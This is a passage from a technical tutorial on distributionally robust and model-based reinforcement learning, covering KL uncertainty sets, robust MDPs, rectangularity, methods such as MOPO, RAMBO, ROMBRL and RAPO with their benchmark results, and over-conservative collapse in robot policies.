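The formula for qᵢ is called *exponential tilting*. It multiplies each probability by a factor that shrinks as the value rises, then rescales them to sum to 1. For B at a radius of 0.51, the best η is log 9 ≈ 2.20. This divides the weight of a success by 9, from 0.9 to 0.1, so success and failure become equally likely. The dual formula then gives (1.609 − 0.511)/2.197 = 0.5, the correct value. It gives 0.33 with η = 1 and 0.35 with η = 5. A poorly chosen η makes the estimate too pessimistic, never too optimistic, provided the expectation is exact. Kim and Sreenath's algorithm,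 RAPO, trains a network to predict η.

For a small radius, the worst case is approximately

E[V] − √(2ε · Var(V)).

The objective then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. B's variance is 0.09, so a radius of 0.01 gives 0.858 by this approximation and 0.855 exactly. The amount subtracted grows with the square root of the radius, so even a small radius lowers the objective noticeably, but doubling the radius increases the amount subtracted by only about 40 per cent.

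Tilting can also be applied to the weights of whole models. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) does this with draws from a posterior, raising the weight of those in which a decision does badly. The policy from the earlier example earns 7 and 6 in two plausible models and −5 in a third that barely fits the data. The hard worst case ignores how implausible the third model is, so doing nothing for a certain 0 ranks higher. A KL ball takes that implausibility into account. If the third model has a weight of 0.01 and the other two split the rest equally, the policy's guaranteed value stays positive until the ball's radius reaches about 1.9.

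The dual contains the logarithm of an average over next states, which we can't estimate from a single next state. With one sample, −(1/η) log exp(−ηV) is just V, and the robustness disappears. Recorded data with continuous states usually contain only one next state for each exact state and action, but a learned simulator can generate as many as we like. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits a generative model for this purpose.

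Papers with similar names put different objects inside the ball. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) uses the same tilting, but its ball surrounds the policy's action probabilities. The method makes exploration more cautious but does not represent errors in the dynamics.

### What a hard minimum over samples assumes

A simple way to approximate the worst case is to draw m next states and take the lowest value. Each sample has weight 1/m, and the minimum moves all the weight to one of them. The divergence of this new distribution from equal weights is

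1 · log(1 / (1/m)) = log m.

Kim and Sreenath conclude that the minimum over m samples is the correct answer only if the radius is at least log m, which is 1.61 for 5 samples, 2.30 for 10 and 4.61 for 100. If k samples tie for the lowest value, a radius of log(m/k) is enough. With a smaller radius, the worst case is a tilted average, which some authors call a soft minimum. For a continuous distribution, the divergence of a single point is infinite, so no finite radius justifies the hard minimum.

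With a hard minimum, drawing more samples makes the objective more pessimistic. The lowest of m draws from B is 1 only if all m succeed, so it averages 0.9ᵐ, which is 0.53 for six draws and 0.48 for seven. A policy trained on the sampled minimum would tend to choose B with six samples and A with seven, even though the seventh sample adds no new information about B. The number of samples, which is normally chosen to suit the available computing time, therefore also sets the degree of caution.

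### Robust Markov decision processes

A learned simulator predicts one step at a time, so we need a version of DRO for sequences of decisions, which the *robust Markov decision process* provides. It has states, actions and rewards as before, but replaces the single transition distribution P(s′ | s, a) with an uncertainty set 𝒫(s, a) for each state and action. Satia and Lave studied uncertain transition probabilities in 1973, but the modern theory comes mainly from two 2005 papers: the journal version of Iyengar's report, and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

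In an ordinary decision process, the *Bellman equation* defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust version takes the worst average over the uncertainty set:

V(s) = max_a { r(s, a) + γ · min_{p∈𝒫(s,a)} E_{s′∼p}[V(s′)] }.

We can solve it by *robust value iteration*, which starts with any guess for the values. For every state and action, the algorithm computes the worst-case average of the next values, which for a KL ball means a one-dimensional search for η. It multiplies this average by γ, adds the reward, and keeps the result for the best action as the state's new value. Each pass through all the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to the unique solution.

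Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that uncertainty sets based on likelihood or entropy add almost no computation. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and 10 actions, robust value iteration with an approximation to the KL ball took a little less than twice as long as ordinary value iteration.

Both papers derive the set from statistics. If the data contain n records of a state and action, and S next states are possible, Iyengar's radius for a 95 per cent confidence region is

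ε = χ²₀.₉₅(S − 1) / (2n),

where the numerator is the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. B has two outcomes, so the numerator is 3.84. After 100 recorded attempts, the radius is 0.019 and B's guaranteed value is 0.84, well above A's. The radius of 0.51 at which A catches up corresponds to about four attempts, although the formula is only a rough guide with so few. The set is therefore large where data are scarce and small where they are plentiful. A single radius for all states and actions lacks this property.

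Iyengar also measured how robustness affects performance on randomly generated *stopping problems*, in which the decision-maker chooses at each step whether to stop for a reward or accept a penalty to continue. With 95 per cent confidence regions, the robust policy lost about 15 per cent of nominal performance, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. Iyengar attributes this to the two policies choosing differently in only a few critical states. The tests were preliminary and covered three problems of 100 or 200 states. Data were also plentiful, with a million recorded steps for each 100-state problem, so the confidence regions were small.

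### What rectangularity assumes

The robust Bellman equation requires *(s,a)-rectangularity*. This means that the full uncertainty set is the product of the separate sets,

𝒫 = ×_{s,a} 𝒫(s, a),

so any permitted distribution for one state and action can occur together with any permitted distribution for another. Researchers often picture an adversary who picks the worst transitions, and rectangularity lets this adversary choose afresh for each state and action. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows why this makes the problem tractable. For a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which an action is a choice of transition probabilities and the reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Standard algorithms then find the worst model. Without any such structure, computing a policy's worst-case result is NP-hard, even approximately,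 as *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes.

The drawback of a rectangular set is that it can include combinations of errors that no single world could produce. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Suppose we know that between 15 and 45 of the balls are blue, and we bet on red. The true probability of winning is one third, whatever the number of blue balls. But a rectangular set lets the adversary assume a different number of blue balls for each announcement. With 15 blue balls for the first, the probability of "not green" is 45/90. With 45 for the second, the probability of red among the balls that aren't green is 30/75. The product is 0.2, a probability of winning that no possible urn would give.

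A simulator's friction error is the same everywhere, but a rectangular uncertainty set allows the table to be slippery during one movement and sticky during the next, whichever lowers the policy's return more. The effects of these choices can accumulate over a long rollout.

A weaker assumption, *s-rectangularity*, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but jointly for the actions in it. An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows the difference. Of two actions, one leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown. A policy that flips a fair coin between them reaches the good state half the time for every p. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, each action has its own unknown probability and both can be 0, so in the worst case the coin flip never reaches the good state. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review, explains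 that the adversary sees the action before choosing the transitions in the (s,a) case, but must choose them before seeing the action in the s case. The review finds that s-rectangular sets generally give less conservative solutions. But the best policy may then have to randomise, which can be hard to justify to the people who use it.

Rectangularity also seems to let the adversary change the dynamics each time the policy returns to the same state. Iyengar proves that this makes no difference if the policy always acts the same way in the same state, because the worst-case dynamics are then fixed too. It does matter for policies with memory, which could learn the true dynamics and adapt if the dynamics stayed fixed.

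### How the distance changes what counts as possible

The KL divergence is one of several distances in use. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues, 2023) analyses robust policies around a learned simulator using KL, the *chi-square distance* and total variation. The chi-square distance is Σ (qᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²/p̂ᵢ. Total variation, which also appears in the simulation lemma, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a finite list of outcomes, it equals ½ Σ |qᵢ − p̂ᵢ|. The *Wasserstein distance* also accounts for how far the probability moves. It multiplies each amount of probability by the distance it moves, and takes the smallest total over all ways of turning one distribution into the other.

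The next table gives the radii at which B's guaranteed value falls to A's 0.5 and to 0, if success and failure are the only possible outcomes. For the Wasserstein distance, d is the distance between the success and failure states.

| Distance | B falls to 0.5 | B falls to 0 | Can add outcomes with nominal probability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.51 | 2.30 | no |
| Chi-square | 1.78 | 9 | no |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.9 | yes |
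| Wasserstein | 0.4d | 0.9d | yes |

The same radius therefore leads to very different amounts of caution with KL and chi-square. At a radius of 0.51, B's guaranteed value is 0.5 with KL and 0.69 with chi-square. Iyengar proves that a chi-square ball always lies inside the KL ball of the same radius.

The last column matters more for learned simulators. Suppose a simulator predicts that a block will stop at exactly 10 cm, and it really stops at 10.5 cm. The KL divergence between the two is infinite, so a KL ball of any finite radius around this prediction contains only the prediction itself, and a policy trained with it gets no protection. The total variation distance is 1, the same as if the block had stopped at 100 cm. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5 cm, which matches the small size of the error.

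KL sets therefore make most sense when the simulator predicts a broad distribution and may have the probabilities wrong. Wasserstein sets suit a simulator whose predictions are slightly displaced. They have a weakness of their own, because a radius of 0.5 cm also allows a 1 per cent chance that the block lands 50 cm away. If that is where the table ends, a rare disaster can dominate training. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) addresses this with a set that limits a weighted sum of the two,

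(1 − β) · transport cost + β · KL(q‖p̂) ≤ ρ,

where β lies between 0 and 1 and ρ is the radius. The KL term makes it expensive to raise the probability of an outcome that the nominal distribution considers very unlikely.

### How much data a KL set needs

A robust policy depends on rare outcomes, and estimating their probabilities takes data. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (November 2026) work out how many samples it takes to find a policy whose worst-case value is within Δ of the best possible. They assume finite numbers of states and actions, |S| and |A|, rewards between 0 and 1, an (s,a)-rectangular KL set of radius ε, and the ability to sample next states from the nominal dynamics for any state and action. Let p_min be the smallest non-zero transition probability in the nominal dynamics.

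Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about

N₀ = |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ Δ²)

samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For radii up to 1, Wang and colleagues prove that a robust policy needs at most about

N₀ · ( min{ exp(2ε/p_min), 1 + 2√ε/p_min, 2/p_min } + √ε/(1 − γ) ).

They also prove lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat. The table applies their results to γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.01.

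| Radius | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| up to 0.0001 | about N₀ |
| 0.51 | of the order of 100 · N₀ |
| 4.6 or more | about 100 for each state and action |

For these values, the best earlier upper bound was about 10,000 · N₀, even for a tiny radius. The new result shows, for the first time, that a small amount of robustness requires no more data than no robustness. A radius of 0.51, where A matches B, requires much more data. The lower bound shows that much of this extra data is unavoidable, because the tilted average depends heavily on the probabilities of rare bad outcomes.

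The data requirement drops in the last row because the objective no longer depends on how likely each next state is. Once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), which is 4.6 here, the worst case is the hard minimum over all next states with non-zero probability, so we only need enough data to find out which next states are possible.

The cost also depends on the distance. For total variation sets, Wang and colleagues cite an optimal rate of

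|S||A| / ((1 − γ)² Δ²) · min{ 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ) }.

At γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.4, this is about N₀/40, so learning a policy that is robust in total variation can take less data than ordinary reinforcement learning.

These numbers measure computation if the nominal dynamics are those of a fitted simulator, and real trials if the samples have to come from a real system. In both cases, the guarantee covers the KL ball around the dynamics that produced the samples, and the real world may lie outside it.

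This can happen when an outcome is rare. If B truly fails one time in ten, 20 recorded attempts contain no failure about 12 per cent of the time. A simulator that copies the recorded frequencies then predicts that B always yields 1. Since a KL ball can't add an outcome with nominal probability 0, B's guaranteed value is 1 at every radius, and the robust policy chooses B.

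## Training with uncertainty penalties and adversarial models

Robust value iteration computes a value for every state, which is impossible when a state is a camera image or the exact positions of a robot's joints. For such problems, researchers train a neural-network policy on an approximation of the worst case. Some methods lower the reward wherever the simulator's predictions are uncertain, and others alter the simulator to make the current policy perform worse.

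### Four early methods

In 2016, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues introduced EPOpt, which approximates the CVaR objective. It samples simulators with different physical parameters, runs the policy in each, and updates the policy only on the fraction of rollouts with the lowest returns. If that fraction is 10 per cent, 90 of every 100 rollouts are not used in the update. EPOpt also ranks individual rollouts, so it can't distinguish low returns caused by a simulator's parameters from those caused by chance.

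RARL (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains a second policy to disturb the robot, for instance by pushing its foot. This adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's reward. Each policy is held fixed while the other trains. Engineers set the severity of the disturbances by limiting the adversary's force.

Both methods used conventional physics simulators. MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues published in 2020, is meant for a simulator learned from a fixed set of recorded data, a setting called *offline* reinforcement learning. It trains the policy on a penalised reward,

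r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u estimates the simulator's uncertainty, usually from an ensemble, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λu is always at least as large as the harm the simulator's error can do, the return in the penalised simulator is a lower bound on the real return. In practice the harm is unknown, and engineers choose λ by trial.

The choice of λ can change the policy. Suppose an untested shortcut earns 10 in the simulator with an uncertainty of 4, a familiar route earns 7 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and staying put earns 0 with no uncertainty. The shortcut is best for λ below about 0.86, the familiar route is best between 0.86 and 14, and staying put is best above 14.

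MOPO penalizes uncertainty whether or not it affects the return. If a thrown ball may land anywhere in a wide bin, the penalty discourages the throw even though every landing point is a success. RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced in 2022, avoids this by changing the simulator instead of the reward. It alternates between improving the policy and updating the simulator to lower the policy's return, while an extra term keeps the recorded transitions likely under the simulator. The simulator's update is a policy gradient with the next state in place of the action, so next states that lead to high returns become less likely. In the ball example, all landing points lead to the same return, so the average update is zero.

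### What penalties do on real robots

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) provides the evidence that penalties work on hardware. Its simulator, RWM-U, is a recurrent network that takes the last 32 observations and actions as input. Five output heads each predict a Gaussian for the next observation, and u is the variance of their five means. Li and colleagues train the policy with MOPO's penalised reward and PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and call the combination MOPO-PPO. Imagined rollouts start from recorded observations and last 100 steps, or two seconds of movement.

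On recorded movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, disagreement among the five heads grew with the prediction error. This is better than in the ensembles tested by Khan and Šiljak and by Berger and colleagues, where disagreement could fall while the error rose. However, the heads share one recurrent network, so an error in its features affects all of them and may not show up as disagreement.

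Li and colleagues trained policies with several values of λ for ANYmal D and for Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in imagination, but the robots collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or more, the robots stood still or made small, ineffective movements. They walked well with λ = 1. The useful range therefore covered less than a factor of four. Weak penalties produce high imagined rewards, so λ has to be chosen using tests outside the learned simulator. The right value also depends on units, because u is a variance and measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its contribution to u by 10,000.

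The next table shows how well the ANYmal D policies performed on the real robot for different mixtures of data from a physics simulator and the robot itself.

| Transitions from the physics simulator | Transitions from the robot | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, so offline training could improve on it. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in a carefully tuned physics simulator scored 0.88, slightly below the best mixture. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last two rows to a lack of risky movements in the robot data. The robot had walked under a competent policy inside a safety boundary, so the data contained few falls, and a policy can't learn to avoid falls in a simulator trained on so few of them.

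These scores don't isolate the penalty's effect, but a comparison in simulation nearly does. Without the ensemble and the penalty, the same kind of simulator and PPO produced walking policies that collided and fell. The penalty mattered less for a robot arm reaching for a target when the data covered the task well.

### ROMBRL and the worst simulator that fits the data

RAMBO's extra term discourages the simulator from contradicting the data but sets no explicit limit. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, add one. In their method, ROMBRL, θ stands for the policy's parameters, φ for the simulator's, and φ̄ for those of the nominal model. The objective is

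max_θ min_{φ∈Φ} J(θ, φ), with Φ = { φ : E_{(s,a)∼data}[ KL(P_φ̄(· | s, a) ‖ P_φ(· | s, a)) ] ≤ ε }.

Here the nominal model is the first argument of the KL divergence, whereas it was the second in the KL balls of robust value iteration. The order matters for a failure to which the nominal model assigns zero probability. The earlier balls exclude every model in which that failure can happen. With the nominal model first, giving the failure probability q makes the divergence at least −log(1 − q), so a ball of radius 0.1 includes models in which the failure happens up to 9.5 per cent of the time.

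The limit also applies to the average over the recorded data, so the set isn't rectangular. One altered network produces a whole rollout, and its errors can persist from step to step as a real simulator's errors do. The average doesn't include states and actions outside the data, where only the network's shared weights restrict the change. The simulator can therefore become most pessimistic where the data provide the least information.

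Chen and colleagues set ε to 10 in all their experiments. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the divergence is half the square of the number of standard deviations between their means. A simulator that predicts 12 numbers could therefore shift each of them by 1.3 standard deviations on every recorded transition, or by about 4 on a tenth of the transitions.

They also prove a guarantee. If Φ contains the real dynamics, the learned policy's shortfall against any comparison policy is, with high probability, at most

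√C / (1 − γ)² · √(4ε + a term that shrinks with more data),

where C measures how poorly the data cover the states and actions that the comparison policy visits. With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and ε = 10, the bound exceeds 60,000, although returns can't exceed 100 when rewards are at most 1. It explains why coverage and a small radius help, but it guarantees nothing at the radius they used. Their formulas for choosing a radius don't settle the matter either, because they assume many records of each state and action, and continuous data usually contain one.

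### The correction for the simulator's response

To enforce the limit, ROMBRL charges the simulator a price ν for each nat of average divergence above ε. The simulator minimises

L(θ, φ, ν) = J(θ, φ) + ν · (average divergence − ε).

RAMBO's approach, with alternating updates and a fixed price, treats the simulator as constant whenever it updates the policy. But a change in the policy also changes which simulator is worst. Chen and colleagues therefore model training as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's response into account. The policy is the leader and the simulator is the follower. If φ*(θ) is the follower's best response, the leader's full gradient is

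dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ · dφ*/dθ.

Alternating updates use only the first term. To find dφ*/dθ, we use the fact that ∂L/∂φ = 0 at the best response for every θ. Differentiating this condition with respect to θ gives, when θ and φ are single numbers,

dφ*/dθ = − (∂²L/∂φ∂θ) / (∂²L/∂φ²).

For example, suppose a robot moves at speed θ, the simulator adds friction φ, and the return is θ(1 − φ). The simulator incurs a penalty of ½φ², so its best response is φ = θ. Alternating updates stop when the policy's gradient, 1 − φ, is zero, which gives a speed of 1 and a return of 0. The correction changes this gradient to 1 − φ − θ, which is zero at a speed of 0.5 and a return of 0.25. The policy slows down because the simulator adds less friction at lower speeds.

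The correction disappears if the simulator is restricted to a fixed set instead of penalized at a fixed rate. Suppose friction can't exceed 0.5 and speed can't exceed 1. The worst friction is 0.5 at any positive speed, so it doesn't depend on the policy, and both methods choose a speed of 1. More generally, when the worst simulator lies on the edge of a fixed set, a small change in the policy moves it along the edge, where the return doesn't change to first order. Chen and colleagues' formula also gives a correction of zero there. In ROMBRL, the correction therefore matters only while the simulator hasn't yet reached the worst case for the current policy. That may be most of the time in practice, since both networks keep changing.

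Each round of ROMBRL has four steps:

1. Generate short imagined rollouts in the current simulator, starting from recorded states.
2. Update the policy with the corrected gradient, which includes the responses of both φ and ν.
3. Update the simulator to lower L.
4. Raise ν if the average divergence is above ε, and lower it if it is below.

The simulator has the highest learning rate and the policy the lowest, so that the simulator, as the follower, can keep up with the policy. When the simulator has more than one parameter, the correction contains the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. For a simulator with a million parameters, this matrix has a trillion entries. ROMBRL approximates the matrix with products of sampled gradients, then uses the Woodbury identity, an algebraic rule, to reduce the problem to inverting small matrices. A training epoch takes about 1.8 times as long as with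 MOBILE, a leading penalty method, and 13 per cent longer than with RAMBO.

### How ROMBRL performs

D4RL, the main benchmark, contains recorded data for the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Each robot has four datasets, ranging in quality from random actions to a mixture of medium and expert policies. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. During testing, Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every state change, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the change.

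Across all twelve tasks with noise, ROMBRL averaged 77.7, MOBILE 70.7 and RAMBO 55.8. ROMBRL came first on seven tasks and second on four. The next table covers the nine tasks without random data, which also have noiseless scores. EDAC and RORL train without a simulator, and RORL is designed for robustness.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
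| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL scores 3.1 points lower than MOBILE without noise and 8.1 points higher with it. The lead with noise falls to 5.0 points without the Hopper task with medium and expert data. On that task, MOBILE's scores with noise have a standard deviation of 45.5 across runs, which suggests that at least one run failed. The noiseless scores of the other methods come from a public code repository, so some of their apparent losses under noise may reflect differences between training runs.

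The noise in these tests is redrawn at every step, so the scores are weak evidence of how policies handle persistent errors, such as friction that is always too low. The best radius depends on the noise level. On one Hopper dataset, a radius of 1 was enough at 5 per cent noise but too small at 20 per cent, where radii of 20 and 50 did better.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a *tokamak*, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion. In place of the real device, they used an ensemble of networks fitted to data from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The policy controlled five quantities, including heating power and torque, and had to make a plasma measurement (normalised pressure, electron density or ion rotation) follow a recorded curve. The table gives the total tracking error, so lower is better. CQL, like EDAC, trains without a simulator.

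| Method | Pressure | Density | Rotation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 70.9 | 60.0 | 10.6 | 47.1 |
| CQL | 78.4 | 87.3 | 39.2 | 68.3 |
| EDAC | 63.4 | 112.5 | 95.4 | 90.4 |
| MOBILE | 133.9 | 75.0 | 257.6 | 155.5 |
| RAMBO | 121.1 | 81.3 | 300.3 | 167.6 |

Rotation accounts for most of the difference in the averages, and RAMBO's error there has a standard deviation of 260 across runs. None of the methods was tuned for these tasks. All used settings from Walker2d with medium and expert data, where RAMBO had scored only 19.5 under noise. The results show that ROMBRL needs less tuning, but not how well a tuned RAMBO would do.

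### RAPO and reweighted simulators

ROMBRL changes the simulator's parameters. RAPO, Kim and Sreenath's method, leaves every simulator unchanged and gives more weight to bad outcomes and to simulators in which the policy performs poorly, with a separate budget for each.

The budget for outcomes uses the KL dual, whose worst case depends on a single number η for each state and action. A network called AdvNet predicts η from the state and action. RAPO then samples several next states and estimates their values with a *critic*, a network trained to predict returns. It gives the lower values more weight and trains the critic on the resulting robust average. PPO updates the policy with advantages based on this average.

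Small errors in η only slightly lower the computed worst-case value because the dual is flat near its maximum. In the earlier example with a radius of 0.51, the best η is 2.20 and the correct worst-case value is 0.5. An η of 2.0 gives 0.498 and an η of 1.8 gives 0.489, so doubling the error in η makes the shortfall about four times as large.

Kim and Sreenath introduced AdvNet to avoid a separate numerical search for every η. Their pseudocode still corrects each prediction by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval until the divergence matches the budget, which reduces how much computation the network can save.

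The budget for simulators works on an ensemble. RAPO scores each simulator k by h_k, the average value of the next states it produces under the current policy, and sets its weight to

w_k ∝ ρ_k · exp(−β h_k),

where ρ_k is the starting weight. Kim and Sreenath call this *Boltzmann reweighting*. A search finds the β at which the divergence from the starting weights equals the budget. With four equally weighted simulators and scores of 10, 9, 8 and 5, β = 0.2 gives weights of 16, 19, 23 and 42 per cent and a divergence of 0.08 nats. β = 0.5 raises the worst simulator's weight to 69 per cent, for a divergence of 0.46. Unlike EPOpt, RAPO never discards the better simulators completely.

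The two budgets are added together, because the divergence of the whole process equals the divergence of the simulator weights plus the average divergence of the rollouts within each simulator. The rollout part grows with the horizon. If later steps are discounted by γ, a limit of δ per step allows a total of up to δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.01 nats per step allows up to 1 nat per rollout.

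Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on Walker2d and three other simulated walking robots. They trained with mass, inertia, friction and motor strength between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values, then tested by varying one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5. Their plots show RAPO's returns close to ordinary PPO's inside the training range and well above them outside it. Removing AdvNet or the reweighting lowered the returns outside the range, and removing both lowered them most. Larger ensembles helped, with smaller gains at larger sizes. Walker2d's normalised return rose from 0.65 with 4 simulators to 0.73 with 16 and 0.75 with 32.

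In the paper's simulation, a quadrotor carries a load on a cable and has to move the load along a curve. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The out-of-distribution test used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and random disturbances over twice the range. PPO-DR is PPO with domain randomisation.

| Method | Crashes out of distribution | Error out of distribution (cm) | Error in distribution (cm) |
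|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO-DR | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

Robust training with RAPO reduces accuracy by 0.1 cm under familiar conditions, while EPOpt reduces it by 1.6 cm. The errors exclude crashed flights, so methods that crash often look more accurate than they are. The crash rates are based on 20 flights, so a result of no crashes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent.

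The load and cable stay the same throughout a flight, so this tests persistent errors better than ROMBRL's noise does. But RAPO's simulators are physics programs with adjustable masses and lengths, and the test changes those same quantities. Engineers with a learned simulator don't have a list of quantities that might be wrong. They would have to use an ensemble of learned models, and reweighting can't correct an error that all the models share.

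### Do alternating updates cause over-conservatism?

Chen and colleagues argue that RAMBO's alternating updates often make policies over-conservative by training them to guard against all possible dynamics. Their main evidence is a comparison of three update rules on Walker2d with medium data. Alternating updates gave the lowest return. Adding the leader–follower correction with a fixed penalty weight raised the return only slightly, and the full method, which also adapts the weight, did much better.

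The large gain therefore came with the adaptive penalty that keeps the simulator within its limit. The experiment didn't test alternating updates with this penalty. In theory, that combination should work well if the simulator adapts quickly, because the correction is zero at the exact worst case. The experiment also covered only one task, so it can't show how general the result is. In the example with speed and friction, alternating updates produced the faster, less cautious policy.

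RAMBO's benchmark score is 13 points below MOBILE's without noise and drops by 20 per cent when noise is added. This suggests a problem other than over-conservatism, because an over-conservative policy should perform worse without noise but lose little more when noise is added.

In D4RL, Hopper and Walker2d get 1 point for every step they stay upright, up to 1,000 steps, plus a reward for moving forwards. On the benchmark's scale, standing still for a whole episode scores about 31.3 for Hopper and 21.7 for Walker2d. RAMBO's worst scores include 13.7 on Walker2d with medium data and noise. A robot that was merely too cautious would have scored higher, so RAMBO's robot almost certainly fell over.

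When trained on random data, however, ROMBRL scored 31.3 on Hopper and 21.7 on Walker2d, with standard deviations of 0.1. These were the best results of any method on those two tasks, but the policies probably achieved them by standing still. With 10 per cent noise, the Hopper score was again 31.3. ROMBRL can therefore also produce a policy that does nothing, at least when the data contain no useful movement.

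Methods that don't alternate between two policies also become too cautious. Li and colleagues trained their robots without an adversary, but the robots stood still when λ was too large. EPOpt doesn't alternate either, and on the quadrotor it lost more accuracy under familiar conditions than RARL, which does.

Alternating updates may still make training unstable. When Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate of ROMBRL's policy to match the simulator's, the score on one Hopper dataset fell to about 3.3. Standing still earns about ten times that, so this policy also failed because the robot fell over, not because the policy was over-conservative.

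## Over-conservative collapse: what it is, what causes it and how it shows in experiments

In *over-conservative collapse*, a policy gives up nearly all the reward it could earn in order to avoid failures that are implausible or would do little harm. For example, a walking robot can score badly because it falls over or because it never takes a step. If robust training makes the robot stand still, over-conservative collapse is the likely cause.

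### Telling collapse apart from other problems

A policy is sometimes right to give up reward. In the narrow-gap example, refusing to try is sensible if the position of the robot's hand really varies by 2 cm, but it is a collapse if the position varies by only 0.2 cm and the simulator exaggerates the noise. Engineers can't tell from behaviour alone whether caution is justified. They also need to know how likely the failure is in reality and how much harm it would do.

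Researchers also use "collapse" for a loss of randomness, when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one action too early in training and stops exploring. The *entropy* of the action probabilities measures this randomness, but not how cautious the policy is. A policy that always grasps a block correctly has zero entropy and a high return, but one that moves the arm at random, far from the block, has high entropy and a return of zero.

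Adversarial training can also be unstable, because the policy and the adversary keep adapting to each other. Engineers can tell instability from collapse by computing the robust training objective for two reference policies, one that does nothing and one that performs the task competently. If doing nothing scores higher, the objective favours inaction, and better optimisation would only produce it sooner. If the competent policy scores higher and training still ends in a bad policy, the optimisation has failed. ROMBRL with the raised learning rate is an example, since its policy scored lower than standing still would have.

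### Why a small drop under perturbation proves little

A natural measure of robustness is how much a policy's reward drops when the system is perturbed, but this drop can be zero for a policy that does nothing. For example, ROMBRL's score on Hopper with random data stayed the same when the noise doubled, because the noise was proportional to the robot's movement and hardly affected a robot that stood still.

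An experiment in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) shows that counting failures has the same weakness. In the simulation, a robot arm tilts an orange block so that a green block on top of it slides onto a blue one. A *safety filter* checks each action before the arm carries it out, and substitutes a safer action if it predicts a failure. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful recordings of a human-controlled arm, each with 20 settings of the green block's mass, friction and bounciness. LUCID is their method. The last column gives the share of recordings that led to no failure in any of the 20 settings.

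| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | No failure in 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 47% | 20% | 10% |
| Trained in the nominal model | 31% | 40% | 29% | 11% |
| LUCID | 34% | 11% | 55% | 77% |
| LUCID without its in-distribution constraint | 5% | 6% | 89% | 90% |

The filter with the best figure in the last column completes the task only 5 per cent of the time. Even the full LUCID cut failures by 36 points but raised successes by only one, so most of the drop in failures came from attempts that were left unfinished. Much of this is probably due to the replay, in which the recorded actions continue unchanged after the filter has moved the arm. LUCID did raise success when the policy could react to what it saw.

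An evaluation should report nominal reward, perturbed reward, failure rate and task success rate. The two rewards show how well the policy performs and how much reward it loses under perturbation. The failure rate distinguishes a robot that falls from one that stands still, and the success rate reveals inactivity when the policy also gets reward for something other than the task, such as staying upright. Reporting the score for doing nothing is also useful, because on Hopper it is nearly a third of an expert's score.

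### When doing nothing becomes the best choice

Pessimism lowers the estimated value of every risky action, but it leaves the value of doing nothing unchanged if the outcome of doing nothing is certain. Suppose a robot's task takes 100 steps and fails with probability 0.01 at each step. The reward is 10 for finishing, −2 for failing and 0 for not starting. The robot finishes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, so starting is worth 2.4 on average. Starting is worthwhile whenever the chance of finishing is above one in six.

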